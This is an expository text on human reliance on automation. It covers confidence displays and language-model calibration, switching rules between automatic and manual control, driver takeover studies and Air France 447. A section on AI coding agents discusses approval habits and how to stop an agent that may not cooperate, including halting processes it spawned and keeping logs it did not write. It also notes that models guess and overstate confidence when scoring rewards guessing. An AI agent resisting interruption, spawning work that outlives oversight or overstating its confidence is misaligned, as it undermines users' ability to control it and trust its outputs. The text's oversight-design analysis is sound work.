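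The improvement may not be the kind an operator most needs. In two earlier studies from the same laboratory, greater transparency made people better at telling right advice from wrong, mostly by getting them to accept more of the right advice. It helped them less in rejecting wrong advice and made them more willing to agree in general. Another study the researchers cite, by Adella Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), found that more transparency led people to reject less of the wrong advice. An explanation can make an aid seem competent even if nobody has checked its reasoning.

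*Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) found little benefit of any kind. People recruited online steered a ship among six others, one of which was hostile. The hostile ship either hunted the participant's ship by closing in on it or shadowed it by copying its moves. Participants had to move and watch how the others responded to work out which ship was hostile and whether it was hunting or shadowing. In earlier studies, people without an aid had managed this about half the time.

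In one study, an aid highlighted the ship most likely to be hostile, and half of the 128 participants also saw an explanation of why it chose that ship. The highlighting made people faster and more accurate, although they still fell short of the best possible performance. The explanation had limited effects on everything the researchers measured.

Patton and colleagues note that users may not read explanations, particularly in a demanding task where they have to keep watching while they read. To check the statement, participants also had to remember how each ship had moved over the last several turns, which was already the hard part of the task. The students planning missions, by contrast, could compare the stated factors with what was on their screens. An explanation seems more likely to expose an error when the operator can still see the evidence, and even then only if the operator has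 a reason to check it.

### Confidence in language models

A language model can express confidence in a percentage it writes, in its choice of words, or in the probabilities it calculates internally for each possible next word. Users normally see only the words, which can sound equally sure about a well-known statute and a case that doesn't exist.

The confidence percentages that models state with their answers have been unreliable on hard questions. Long Phan and colleagues (2025) asked models to give one with each answer to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a collection of very difficult academic questions. The leading models of early 2025 got most answers wrong while stating high confidence, with calibration errors of more than 70 points out of 100. The researchers had selected questions that earlier models failed, which makes any model look worse than it would in ordinary use, and later models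 have scored much higher. The result still shows that a model's stated confidence can stay high even when it fails at most of a task.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that models guess when unsure partly because of how developers score them. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model scores more by guessing. The paper proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. An answer with probability p of being right then earns p − 3(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only if p is above 0.75.

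Developers can also train for calibration directly. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Mehul Damani and colleagues rewarded a model for right answers and penalised it when its stated confidence differed from the result. Its calibration improved with no loss of accuracy, whereas training only for right answers made calibration worse. Overconfidence therefore depends partly on how a model is trained, though a lawyer can't tell from the interface how a provider trained its model.

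Readers also make errors of their own, and Steyvers and colleagues found that they overestimate how often a model is right. When the researchers changed the wording of the model's explanations to reflect its internal probabilities, people's estimates moved closer to its real accuracy, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This suggests that developers could convey doubt in ordinary prose rather than percentages. Practice may also help, since participants in *Learning to Trust* became better at using an AI's stated confidence once they had feedback.

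Marusich, Files and colleagues argue in *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts* that large systems should track uncertainty from each source instead of reporting a single number. Suppose one model extracts the facts from a contract, another finds the relevant law and a third drafts the advice. If each is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, all three are right only 73% of the time. A lawyer who saw only the last model's 90% would be misled, even though that figure was accurate for its own step.

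### Errors that come with high confidence

Confidence displays can't reveal every error. Even the case-by-case display in the controller's example shows 95% confidence on some wrong labels. Near storms, the aid mislabels about 20 of 100 pairs, including 3 or 4 in which both pilots keep to plan.

Such errors become more dangerous if the operator responds to the display by checking only low-confidence outputs. Suppose she used to check half of all outputs at random, and each check of a wrong output had an 80% chance of catching the error. On average, she caught 40 of every 100 errors. If she now checks only the low-confidence outputs, and 80 of the 100 errors are among them, she catches 64. If only 30 are among them, she catches 24. In this simple case, the display helps her catch more errors only if the share of errors it marks as low-confidence is larger than the share of outputs she used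 to check.

An aid is likely to show high confidence in a wrong answer when a condition missing from its training data produces readings like those it was trained on. Bragg and colleagues describe long waves in the atmosphere, 8 to 24 kilometres from crest to crest, whose downdraughts can slow an aircraft in much the same way as ice. A neural network trained only on data from clean and iced aircraft could therefore calculate a high probability of ice in these waves. The researchers hoped that differences in how the aircraft responded to its controls would distinguish the waves from ice, but they had not yet built a method to do this.

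A confidence estimate can come from outside the aid. Taylor describes a display for pilots whose aircraft flies itself in a simulated dogfight, with an estimate such as a 75% chance of winning in the next 30 seconds. In the design, a separate program would calculate this from the automation's record in similar situations. The estimate proved hard to compute, and Taylor thought it would probably have to combine the automation's own assessment with an outside one. The outside assessment adds most when it draws on different data. On the *Royal Majesty*, the autopilot was comparing two dead-reckoning positions, so a display based on that comparison would have shown high confidence until the ship ran aground.

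## When to change mode or take manual control

An operator who concludes that an aid is likely to be wrong still has to decide how much of its work to take over. She can usually take over some of it rather than all or none, and taking manual control can be riskier than leaving a doubtful aid running.

### Options short of full manual control

An operator can usually give up some of the aid's help and keep the rest:

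- She can verify each output before acting on it. The aid goes on doing all its work, and she pays for a check every time.
- She can keep the aid's information but make the decisions herself. The controller might leave the predicted flight paths on her screen and ignore the headings that the aid proposes.
- She can move to a simpler mode. A pilot who doubts the programmed route can have the autopilot hold a heading and altitude that he sets himself, which leaves less to go wrong.
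- She can take over part of the task. The controller might work out the pairs near the storm by hand and leave the clear air to the aid, and a driver might steer while the car controls its speed.
- She can stop the aid and do the whole task by hand. Sometimes she can stop the task as well, for instance by keeping new aircraft out of her sector until the storm has passed.

The right option depends on whether the fault is in the aid's data or its decisions. If the data are good but the decisions are poor, the operator can keep using the aid's information and make the decisions herself. If the data are wrong, the information will be wrong too. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* would still have gone off course if they had steered by hand using the GPS receiver's positions.

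Taking over part of a task also creates a risk that work involving both the person's part and the aid's will be missed. If one aircraft is near the storm and the other is in clear air, the controller may assume that the aid is handling them when she had meant to check the pair herself.

### The switching rule

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, offer a criterion for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. It compares the expected value of each choice, using how often each of them misses a failure or raises a false alarm, how common failures are, and what right and wrong decisions are worth. If only errors carry a cost, the expected loss per case is

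pmC + (1 − p)fK

Here p is the probability of a failure, m is the chance of missing it, C is the loss from a miss, f is the chance of a false alarm when nothing is wrong, and K is the loss from a false alarm. The task should go to whichever has the smaller expected loss, the person or the aid.

Working by hand can be the better choice even when the aid is more accurate, because a missed conflict may be much worse than a false alarm. Suppose 1% of the controller's pairs in settled weather are in conflict. The aid misses 10% of the conflicts and raises a false alarm on 2% of the safe pairs, so it is right about 98% of the time. Working by hand, she misses 4% of the conflicts and raises a false alarm on 10% of the safe pairs, so she is right about 90% of the time. She should still do the job herself if a missed conflict is more than 132 times as bad as a false alarm.

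This comparison suits a designer who is assigning a task in advance. An operator in the middle of the task also has to count the risk of the switch itself. While she is taking over, she may act on an out-of-date picture, use the wrong control or leave something undone that she thinks the aid is still doing. She should therefore switch when

expected loss under automation > expected loss under manual control + expected loss from the switch

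Suppose that all errors are equally serious, that an operator has a 4% risk of error by hand over the next hour, and that switching adds 3 percentage points. Her total risk if she takes manual control is then 7%. She should switch if the aid's risk of error is 10%, but leave the aid on if its risk is 6%, even though she would be safer by hand once she had settled in.

Changing to a simpler mode can be worthwhile even when taking manual control isn't. If the simpler mode has a 5% risk of error and switching to it adds 0.5%, the total risk is 5.5%, which is lower than the aid's current 6% and the 7% for manual control.

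The switch adds risk only once, but she benefits from it for as long as the poor conditions last. If the storm will last two hours, staying with the aid at 6% an hour carries a risk of about 12%. Switching carries a risk of 11%, made up of 8% for two hours by hand and 3% for the switch. Switching is now slightly better, unless she also counts another 3% for handing the work back afterwards.

Workload usually raises the threshold for taking over. If a busy sector raises her own risk of error from 4% to 9%, the total risk of taking over is 12%, including the 3% risk of the switch, and she should keep even the aid that is wrong 10% of the time. Time pressure also raises the threshold when it makes the switch riskier. If having only seconds to work out which aircraft need attention raises the risk of the switch from 3% to 7%, the threshold rises from 7% to 11%.

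Some aids create the workload, however. If the controller spends much of her time dismissing false alarms, turning the alarms off may lower her risk of error, which is a reason to stop using the aid sooner. She can also switch before the workload rises. If a storm is due in 40 minutes, she can take over the affected routes while the sector is quiet and switching is still easy.

### Why leaving and resuming need separate thresholds

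Switching carries a risk in both directions. With the same figures, the controller should leave the aid when its risk rises above 7%. She should resume using it only when its risk falls below 1%, because only then is that risk, plus 3% for the switch, lower than the 4% risk of working by hand. Between 1% and 7%, she should stay in her current mode.

Without that gap, she could keep switching back and forth. Suppose the aid's risk alternates between 6% and 8% over six hours. If she leaves the aid every time its risk passes 7% and returns to it every time the risk drops back, she switches five times. Her expected errors total 0.45, compared with 0.42 if she never switches and 0.29 if she leaves the aid once and stays in manual control.

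The gap should be narrower when she expects conditions to last. If a change will hold for six hours, the 3% risk of switching is only 0.5% an hour, so she should leave above 4.5% and resume below 3.5%. If the storm has cleared for the day and she still waits for 1%, she gives up the aid's help for little reason.

### How people choose between automatic and manual control

In the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray studied how operators chose between automatic and manual control in a simulated plant that pasteurised orange juice. Operators could run each of the plant's two pumps and its heater either way, and they rated their trust in the automation and their confidence in their own manual control. The more their trust exceeded their confidence, the more they used the automation. An operator with moderate trust in the automation would use it if she had little confidence in her manual control,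 but would work by hand if she had a lot.

Operators' choice of control depended on more than the difference between their trust and self-confidence. They also tended to stay with the control they had just been using, and some leaned towards automatic or manual control whatever happened. A statistical model combining these influences explained between 61% and 87% of the variation in how much operators used the three automatic controllers. In another of the experiments, operators looked more often at automation they distrusted, so they could respond to doubt without switching.

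Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, turned this pattern into a model of how the decision develops over time. It builds on decision field theory, a psychological theory in which a person's preference accumulates as they consider the possible outcomes, and they choose once it passes a threshold. The model repeats four steps:

1. The operator's belief about how capable the automation is moves part of the way towards the truth, if she can see how it is performing. If she can't, it drifts back towards her initial belief. Her belief about her own manual capability changes in the same way.
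2. Trust moves part of the way towards her belief about the automation, and self-confidence moves part of the way towards her belief about herself. Random variation stands for everything else that affects them.
3. Her preference for automation is her trust minus her self-confidence.
4. She changes to manual control only if the preference falls below a negative threshold, and back to automation only if it rises above a positive one.

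Gao and Lee compared the model with results from 24 people who ran the same kind of plant in four-minute trials, with faults that affected either the automation or manual control. Half heard sounds that reflected the state of the plant, and the others heard meaningless noise. In any one trial, people nearly always used automatic control either the whole time or not at all.

The threshold allows the model to reproduce this. With a threshold of zero, simulated operators swapped back and forth within each trial, and in the condition Gao and Lee used as their example, the model explained only 6% of the variation in reliance. With a threshold of 0.7, operators never reversed their first decision, and the model explained 4%. With a threshold of 0.27, it explained 79%. Across the four conditions, the figure ranged from 74% to 79%.

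These percentages show that the model can describe the data, which is easier than predicting new data. Gao and Lee chose some of its six settings by searching for values that fitted these same results, and they call for tests on other tasks. The persistence they found is not necessarily sensible. People in the experiment may have stayed in one mode because they had weighed the disadvantages of switching or because their trust was slow to change, and the results would look the same either way.

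People who stop using an aid don't see it recover, which is called the hot stove effect. The model helps explain why this effect is stronger for some aids than for others. The controller can still see the labels while she ignores them, but an operator who has taken over a pump can't see how well the automation would now run it. In Gao and Lee's simulations, people were slower to resume automation when they could judge it only by using it. For that kind of aid, an employer could schedule short trials after a repair instead of waiting for operators' trust to return.

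Raeth and Reising (1998), in _Building the LEM2*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation_, adapted Lee and Moray's equations for combat pilots. They added danger as an influence and gave the model a longer memory based on their reading of other research, although Lee and Moray's data had shown no need for more than the most recent period. They ran the model on an imagined ground-attack mission, so its results are predictions, not evidence of what pilots do.

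### Misjudging one's own skill

If reliance depends on trust minus self-confidence, an operator who judges the aid perfectly can still make the wrong choice by misjudging their own ability. Suppose a controller knows that the aid has a 10% risk of error. She believes that her own risk is 4% and that switching adds 3%, so she takes over, expecting a total of 7%. If her real risk in this traffic is 12%, taking over raises the total risk from 10% to 15%.

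People who make the opposite mistake, underestimating their own skill, keep a poor aid. If the controller's real risk is 4% but she believes it is 10%, she will keep an aid with a 12% risk because she thinks the total risk of taking manual control is 13%, when it is really 7%. Her supervisor might call this overtrust and warn her about the aid, but she already knows the aid's risk and needs a more accurate estimate of her own.

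It is hard for people to learn how well they work by hand while the automation is doing the work. In the plant experiment, operators' self-confidence rose markedly when faults in the automation made them run the plant by hand. Someone whose aid rarely fails rarely has to work by hand, so her view of her own skill may be years old. It may also be based on easy conditions, as when a controller practises by hand in light traffic but usually needs to take over in a storm.

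### Who starts the switch

The operator can decide when to switch, the system can start the change, or the two can agree on it. Raeth and Reising describe two forms of agreement developed in the US Air Force's Pilot's Associate programme. In one, the crew decided before the mission which work the automation would do in each phase. In the other, the computer estimated the pilot's workload during the flight and proposed taking on tasks, and the pilot could refuse. Agreeing in advance takes none of the pilot's attention during the mission, but it can't allow for anything the crew didn't foresee. Proposals made during the flight can allow for unforeseen events, but the pilot has to consider them when he is busiest.

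In *Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations*, Montgomery (2001) describes two experiments for NASA that compared ways of starting a switch to automatic control. Students kept the water in two reservoirs within limits while watching four gauges and clicking on a bar whenever it turned red. In some conditions the student decided when a computer should take over the gauges, and in others the computer took over when the student's performance fell below a set standard.

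The table gives results from the first experiment, which had 17 students. An accidental response is a key press for the gauges while the computer was handling them, and it suggests that the student had lost track of the mode. The table gives these key presses as a share of the screen updates in that mode.

| Who started the switch | Average updates with gauges automated | Gauge warnings caught | Accidental responses |
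|---|---|---|---|
| Student, in both directions | 19 | 86% | 1.4% |
| Computer to automation, student back to manual | 53 | 93% | 6.1% |
| Computer, in both directions | 30 | 87% | 9.4% |

Students used the automation least when they controlled it themselves, and they missed more gauge warnings as a result. They also scored the most points, but the scoring gave no points for warnings that the computer handled. When Montgomery adjusted for this, their advantage disappeared. The clearest benefit of letting students start mode changes themselves was that they rarely forgot which mode they were in.

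The second experiment, with 18 students, added a method in which the computer sounded a tone when a change was due and the student pressed the key. If the student ignored the tone, the mode indicator changed colour, ending in red. With this method, students made no more accidental responses than when the computer switched to automation and they switched back. Montgomery suggests that taking part in the change helped them to remember it. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't compare this method with one in which the computer switched in both directions.

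Montgomery also compared two rules for triggering a change. Under one, the mode changed as soon as performance passed a limit. Under the other, it changed only after performance stayed poor for two updates in a row. Students scored higher with the slower rule (1,577 points against 1,377) and spent less time in automation. Like separate thresholds, waiting for a second poor update stops a brief lapse from causing a switch.

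The computer in these experiments was responding to an overloaded student, and its gauge monitoring wasn't in doubt. The results are therefore more useful for deciding how to switch than when to abandon an unreliable aid. A failing aid may also give no signal that it is time to take over.

Moray, Toshiyuki Inagaki and Makoto Itoh argued in 2000 that automation should have the final authority when a decision is too urgent to wait for a person. An engine failure just before take-off is a standard example, because a pilot who hesitates may no longer have enough runway to stop.

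### Takeover requests in automated cars

Cars that drive themselves for part of a journey need a rule for handing control back to a driver who may not be watching the road. UN Regulation No. 157, which came into force in 2021, sets one for automated lane keeping on motorways. It originally covered speeds up to 60 km/h, and a 2022 amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. UN working groups have since drafted a broader regulation for automated driving.

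The regulation requires the car to ask the driver to take over when it approaches the limits of what it can handle, and to keep driving while it waits. It must make the request more insistent within four seconds. If the driver doesn't respond, the car slows to a stop with its hazard lights on. It must normally wait at least ten seconds before starting this manoeuvre, but may start immediately after a severe failure.

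For an event the car can predict, such as the end of the motorway, the request must come early enough for the car to stop beforehand even if the driver never responds. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds. If it then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the usual maximum for this manoeuvre, it needs about another 160 metres. It therefore has to detect the event more than half a kilometre ahead.

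The car must also monitor whether the driver is available, using signs such as eye closure and head movements, and warn a driver who seems unavailable. The driver can take over at any time without waiting for a request. In terms of the switching rule, the car's ability to stop by itself limits the loss if the driver fails to take over. Some risk remains because a stationary car in a motorway lane is a hazard, and ten seconds may be too short for some drivers to understand the traffic around them.

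### Approving and interrupting AI agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. The user can approve each action before it happens, or let the agent proceed and interrupt it if something looks wrong. In planning mode, the agent still reads the code and proposes changes but doesn't make them.

In February 2026, Anthropic published figures on how people use these options. According to Blockchain News, new users let the agent run without individual approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

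One reading is that experienced users stop checking every step and instead watch for trouble. The Decoder gave less weight to the increase in interruptions and concluded that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both readings fit the numbers, because the interruption rate nearly doubled but experienced users still let more than nine in ten turns run without interruption.

The figures don't show whether either group was supervising well. Someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one and has less need to interrupt, so a low interruption rate may mean close supervision. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, and people who had bad results may have left before reaching 750 sessions. Anthropic adds, in The Greek Courier's reprint of the study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that approving every action was the default setting, so part of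 the shift may come from users changing the settings to suit themselves. The agent also sometimes pauses to ask for feedback, which lets the user step in without having noticed a problem.

Anthropic has since changed the default on several of its plans to auto mode, in which a separate model screens the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as risky. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* explains the change by reporting that users approve 97% of permission requests, which suggests that approving has become a habit. Anthropic says auto mode did at least as well as manual review on every measure it tested.

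Like other acceptance rates, the 97% figure is weak evidence of carelessness, because nearly all the requests may be harmless. Planting a few harmful requests would be a better test. It is still reasonable to worry that users will approve requests out of habit. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a user has to read hundreds of harmless ones for every dangerous one.

Anthropic also reports that auto-mode users on its business plans submit about 25% more code changes for review. These users may have been more productive to begin with, and the figure doesn't measure the quality of the changes. Because Anthropic sells the product, an independent test would be stronger evidence than its own claims.

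### What stopping an agent midway requires

When a user approves each action, every request is a natural place to stop, but an agent that runs freely can be interrupted halfway through a job, and the user then takes over whatever state it has left. Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 customer records to a new database, deleting each from the old one as it goes, and the user stops it after 6,000. Neither database is now complete, and a program that uses only one of them will fail to find some customers.

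The user needs a way to stop the agent that works even if the agent doesn't cooperate, such as ending its process or revoking its passwords. A typed instruction to stop works only if the agent reads and follows it. The user also has to stop anything the agent has started, such as other agents, scheduled jobs or commands still running on another machine. Closing the chat window may leave all of these running.

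The user then needs a log of what the agent did, preferably one the agent didn't write. Without it, the user can't tell whether record 6,001 was copied, deleted, both or neither. Designers can reduce this problem by grouping actions so that each group either finishes completely or has no effect, as many databases do when processing payments.

Checkpoints can undo only some of an agent's actions. When Anthropic introduced them in Claude Code in 2025, they could restore files that the agent had changed with its editing tools, but not reverse the effects of commands it had run, and no checkpoint can recall a sent email. A user who wants to be able to stop an agent safely should therefore require approval for actions that can't be undone, such as sending messages, paying money or deleting the only copy of something, even if the agent does everything else without approval.

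Waiting for a clean stopping point is sometimes better than stopping the agent immediately. Suppose the agent will reach one in five minutes, stopping now would leave a mess that takes 30 minutes to sort out, and a serious mistake would take ten hours to repair. Waiting is better if the chance of such a mistake in those five minutes is below 5%, since 5% of ten hours is 30 minutes. If the user has just seen the agent delete the wrong folder, the chance is probably far higher, and the user should stop it at once.

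## How well people perform after taking over

The switching rule uses a single number for the risk of a switch, but a takeover has several steps, and any of them can go wrong. Researchers often judge a takeover by how quickly a person takes the controls, which is easy to record but a poor predictor of how well the person then does the task.

### The steps of a takeover

*A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* divides a driver's takeover into perception, cognition, decision-making and response. For operators in general, the steps are roughly these:

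1. The operator notices that she needs to take over. On the *Royal Majesty*, the second officer took manual control only when the ship veered and heeled, about five minutes before it grounded.
2. She rebuilds her picture of the situation. A controller who has just left advisory mode may not know which of the aid's headings pilots are already following.
3. She chooses an action. A pilot who mistakes tailplane ice for wing ice will make the stall worse.
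4. She regains stable control. A driver may steer back into the lane so hard that the car crosses the other side of it.

An operator is out of the loop when she no longer follows the task closely enough to take over well, so she has more to do at the second step. The steps can also overlap or come in a different order. For example, a driver can grab the wheel before he knows why the car signaled him to take over.

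In *Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control* (2017), Schwarz, Brown and colleagues had 20 people answer trivia questions on a tablet in a moving simulator while the car drove itself. When the car signalled them to take over before an event such as a sharp curve, they did so in 4.1 seconds on average. But their gaze often took more than 20 seconds to return to normal, and their quick steering corrections varied more in the first 30 seconds than in the next 30. The researchers concluded that a driver might be vulnerable for 15 to 25 seconds after taking over.

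Those longer times are probably overestimates. The researchers measured gaze as the share of time a driver looked at the road, averaged over 17 seconds. If each average covers the previous 17 seconds, a driver who went from looking at the road 10% of the time to 80% at the moment of taking over would need about 15 seconds to reach an average of 70%. Some of the extra steering may also have been a normal response to the curves and obstacles. The experiment does show that drivers took the controls before they were driving normally, but how long before is uncertain.

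A longer warning helps only if drivers use it. Before a motorway exit, the simulator gave three increasingly urgent alerts over 30 seconds. The largest group of drivers took over after about 22 seconds, just after the last alert began. They may have spent that time watching the road or carrying on with the trivia, for which the researchers had offered a bonus. Schwarz and colleagues describe another simulator study, in which drivers had either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Drivers could take over within a couple of seconds in both cases, but those with five seconds braked more and had less time to check their blind spots.

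### Why a fast first response can be a poor one

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, reports an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds across 520 cases from the research literature, with study averages ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Across 1,143 cases reported by four vehicle manufacturers, the average was 1.14 seconds. The manufacturers' drivers were presumably test drivers who were already watching the road, so their average is a poor guide to how quickly an ordinary driver would respond. Takeover times in real cars can also differ substantially from those in simulators, according to the review.

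A driver can take over quickly but still respond late to the danger. Suppose one driver takes the wheel after two seconds, spends three more working out what is wrong, and then brakes. Another looks at the road for three seconds first, then takes over and brakes half a second later. The second driver brakes a second and a half earlier than the first, despite taking over later.

*The Human Factors of Transitions in Highly Automated Driving* (Louw, 2017) reports a series of simulator experiments that took drivers out of the loop for short periods by hiding the road behind simulated fog, giving them another task, or both. The view then cleared, and drivers had to decide whether they needed to take over. In the first critical event, 19 of 73 drivers crashed (26%). The further out of the loop drivers had been, the longer they took to take over, but they controlled the car no worse afterwards.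 Louw suggested that starting to avoid the hazard while there is still plenty of room may matter more for safety than taking over quickly.

Greater awareness of the situation doesn't guarantee a better takeover either. According to *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), drivers with greater situation awareness put their hands back on the wheel sooner, but did not always take over sooner, especially in complex situations. A study it cites found that awareness before the takeover had no significant effect on collision risk or the quality of the driver's path, while mental stress made both worse. A driver may know where every car is and still have too little attention left to choose a gap and steer into it. This fits *Highly automated driving*, which found that working memory best predicted whether a driver avoided a collision, followed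 by hand-eye coordination and driving experience.

### Where drivers are looking

Drivers in Louw's experiments looked around more when the car was driving itself than when they were driving, and their gaze was generally more scattered the further out of the loop they were. Differences between the groups disappeared within three seconds of the view clearing, in many cases before the drivers had taken over. That may be why drivers who had seen only fog took longer to respond but steered and braked as well as the others once they did.

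A takeover request can draw a driver's eyes off the road. Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten (2022), in *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving*, studied 30 people on public roads in a car that seemed to drive itself but was secretly controlled by a person. Participants looked at the road less than when they drove manually, and their glances away lasted longer. When they received a takeover request, they looked down at the instrument panel. A designer can avoid this by putting the request near the driver's view of the road ahead, where Louw recommended placing any information drivers need during automated driving.

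### Failures that come without warning

In a silent failure, the car stops driving properly without warning the driver, who has to notice from the car's movement. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (2020), had 20 people supervise a simulated car on a bend at about 18 mph. In every trial, the car began to drift at a rate that would take it off the road in about 2 to 20 seconds if the driver did nothing. In half the trials, participants also listened for target letters in a stream of speech.

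When the car drifted more slowly, drivers took longer to respond but had more time left before leaving the road. On the researchers' fitted line, a driver with two seconds before leaving the road takes over after about 0.95 seconds, with about 1.05 seconds left. A driver with five seconds takes over after about 2.9 seconds, with about 2.1 seconds left. The slower response is safer here, so response times are hard to compare without knowing how much time each driver had.

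Listening for letters reduced drivers' margin by only about 0.1 seconds on average. It also made their timing somewhat more variable and their first steering movement about 12% smaller. Drivers left the road in only 0.25% of trials.

Those small differences matter more when there is little time. The researchers used their results to predict how often drivers would leave the road, assuming that a driver needs at least half a second to steer back. For a failure that gives the driver two seconds, the predicted rate was 1.3% without the listening task and 4.4% with it. They also considered a car that stops steering at a bend and goes straight on. It leaves its lane in 1.6 seconds on a typical rural road at 60 mph, and in 2.7 seconds on a motorway at 70 mph. If drivers took one second longer than they did in the experiment, the car would end up outside its lane in more than 75% of such failures.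 On the motorway bend, the average driver would have 1.3 seconds left in the experiment's conditions, but only 0.3 seconds after the extra delay.

A delay of that size is plausible. Participants knew failures were coming, had their hands loosely on the wheel, looked ahead and faced no traffic. Mole and colleagues regard their predictions as a lower bound for real roads, although their simulator lacked the motion and sound that might alert a driver sooner.

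Cars that do give a warning may give it too late. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) tested two real cars at the limits of what their steering systems could handle. When the cars left the lane, they had asked the driver to take over only about half a second earlier. With an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, a driver who waited for the request would nearly always be too late, much as in a silent failure.

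### Predicting who will catch a failure

If an operator's condition predicts how well she will take over, an employer could reduce her workload before the aid fails. Researchers at the University of Western Australia tested for this link in simulated air traffic control. They call stepping in when automation fails "return to manual". When the automation misses conflicts, they measure what share of them a person resolves and how long this takes.

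In *Return-to-Manual Performance can be Predicted Before Automation Fails* (2022), 102 participants supervised an aid that found and resolved conflicts between aircraft by itself. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with 204 students. Half used the same aid, and half used one that only highlighted aircraft on converging paths at the same altitude. Each aid missed six of 30 conflicts. Every three minutes, the students rated their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement from 1 to 10. The researchers compared the last two sets of ratings before each miss with how the student then handled the conflict.

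The table shows what happened when a person's rating rose one point above their own average. The engagement result instead compares people with each other.

| Rating | 2022, aid resolves conflicts | 2025, aid resolves conflicts | 2025, aid highlights aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | No effect | Odds of resolving the conflict 1.51 times lower | Odds 2.02 times lower; 5.8 seconds slower |
| Fatigue | 5.2 seconds faster, only in people with low average fatigue | No effect | Odds 1.71 times lower |
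| Trust | 9.8 seconds slower, mainly in people with high average trust | No effect | Odds 1.54 times higher |
| Engagement | Not measured | 3.4 seconds faster in more engaged people | No effect |

The results in the first two columns are almost entirely different, although both columns cover the same aid and the same number of people. Rising trust predicted slower responses in 2022 and better detection in the combined results of 2025. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that trust in the later study may have reflected a better understanding of when the aid would fail, but they didn't measure this. The difference could also be due to chance. One analysis contains 24 tests (four ratings, three statistical effects for each, and two outcomes), and about one of them would reach significance even if no rating predicted anything.

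Workload has the best support in the later study. With the two aids combined, a one-point rise in workload lowered the odds of resolving a missed conflict by a factor of 1.75. A controller who would normally catch 80% of the aid's misses would then catch about 70%. A one-point rise in fatigue lowered the odds by a factor of 1.40, which would bring her rate down to 74%. The 2022 study found no effect of workload, though, so an employer should want a further replication before basing a staffing system on workload.

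The type of aid made a clearer difference. Students whose aid resolved conflicts itself took 12.1 seconds longer to deal with the ones it missed (d = 0.46, close to a medium effect), but they didn't resolve significantly fewer of them. They also trusted the aid much more (d = 0.95).

Skill at the manual task helps too. In *Operator selection for human-automation teaming* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2024), people first judged whether pairs of aircraft would conflict, then supervised an aid that detected conflicts. Those who did better on the manual test intervened faster and more accurately when the aid failed, but much of the variation between people remained unexplained. Students in the 2025 experiment took a similar test beforehand, judging 560 pairs for 3.5 seconds each, so the two articles may describe some of the same people. If they do, they aren't independent evidence.

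### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The final report by the BEA, France's accident investigation bureau, describes a takeover in which the first step went quickly and the others failed.

The aircraft was cruising at about 35,000 feet at night, with two copilots in the cockpit while the captain rested. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, the readings became inconsistent, and the autopilot disconnected. Within seconds, one copilot announced he had the controls. He pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. It stalled roughly a minute after the autopilot disconnected.

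The crew had poor information for working out what was happening. They noticed that they had lost the airspeed readings, but no message appeared to show that the computers had detected a disagreement between the probes. The flight director, which shows a pilot how to move the controls, disappeared and came back several times, and sometimes it displayed a nose-up command. The loss of valid airspeed had also switched off the protection that normally stops an A330 from stalling.

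The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it. It then stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled, because the measured speed had fallen so low that the computers rejected the data. When the pilot later eased the nose down, which was the right response, the speed became valid again and the warning came back. A pilot who judged his actions by the warning would have concluded that easing the nose down was wrong.

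The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected but didn't identify the stall in time either. The aircraft hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection.

The crew would probably have been safer if they had reacted more slowly at first. Ice made the airspeed readings wrong for about a minute at most, and if the crew had kept the pitch and engine power near their cruise settings, the aircraft would have flown on while they worked out the problem. The BEA found that other crews had lost their airspeed readings in a similar way and survived, so crews can survive a sudden handover with confusing cues.

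### Should people and automation share a task?

Young and Stanton (2023), in *To automate or not to automate*, see Air France 447 as a sign that the old problems of automation persist. As a remedy, they propose the cliff-edge principle, that "tasks should be controlled either by human or by automation". They argue that designers should keep people in control until automation can do the whole task with perfect reliability, then move straight to full automation.

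They argue that partial automation leaves people with the job they do worst, which is waiting for a rare failure and then responding well. The automation handles the easy cases, so the person gets little practice and takes over only in the hard ones. Making the automation more reliable but not perfect worsens this problem, as in Endsley's automation conundrum. Designers can instead use the same sensors to inform people. A car that can measure the distance to the vehicle ahead could warn the driver that he is closing on it too fast, and leave the braking to him.

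Young and Stanton allow some exceptions to this principle. Traction control takes over part of driving without trouble because it needs no conscious attention, and some fast jets are impossible to fly without a computer. The principle therefore applies to tasks that a person would otherwise control consciously.

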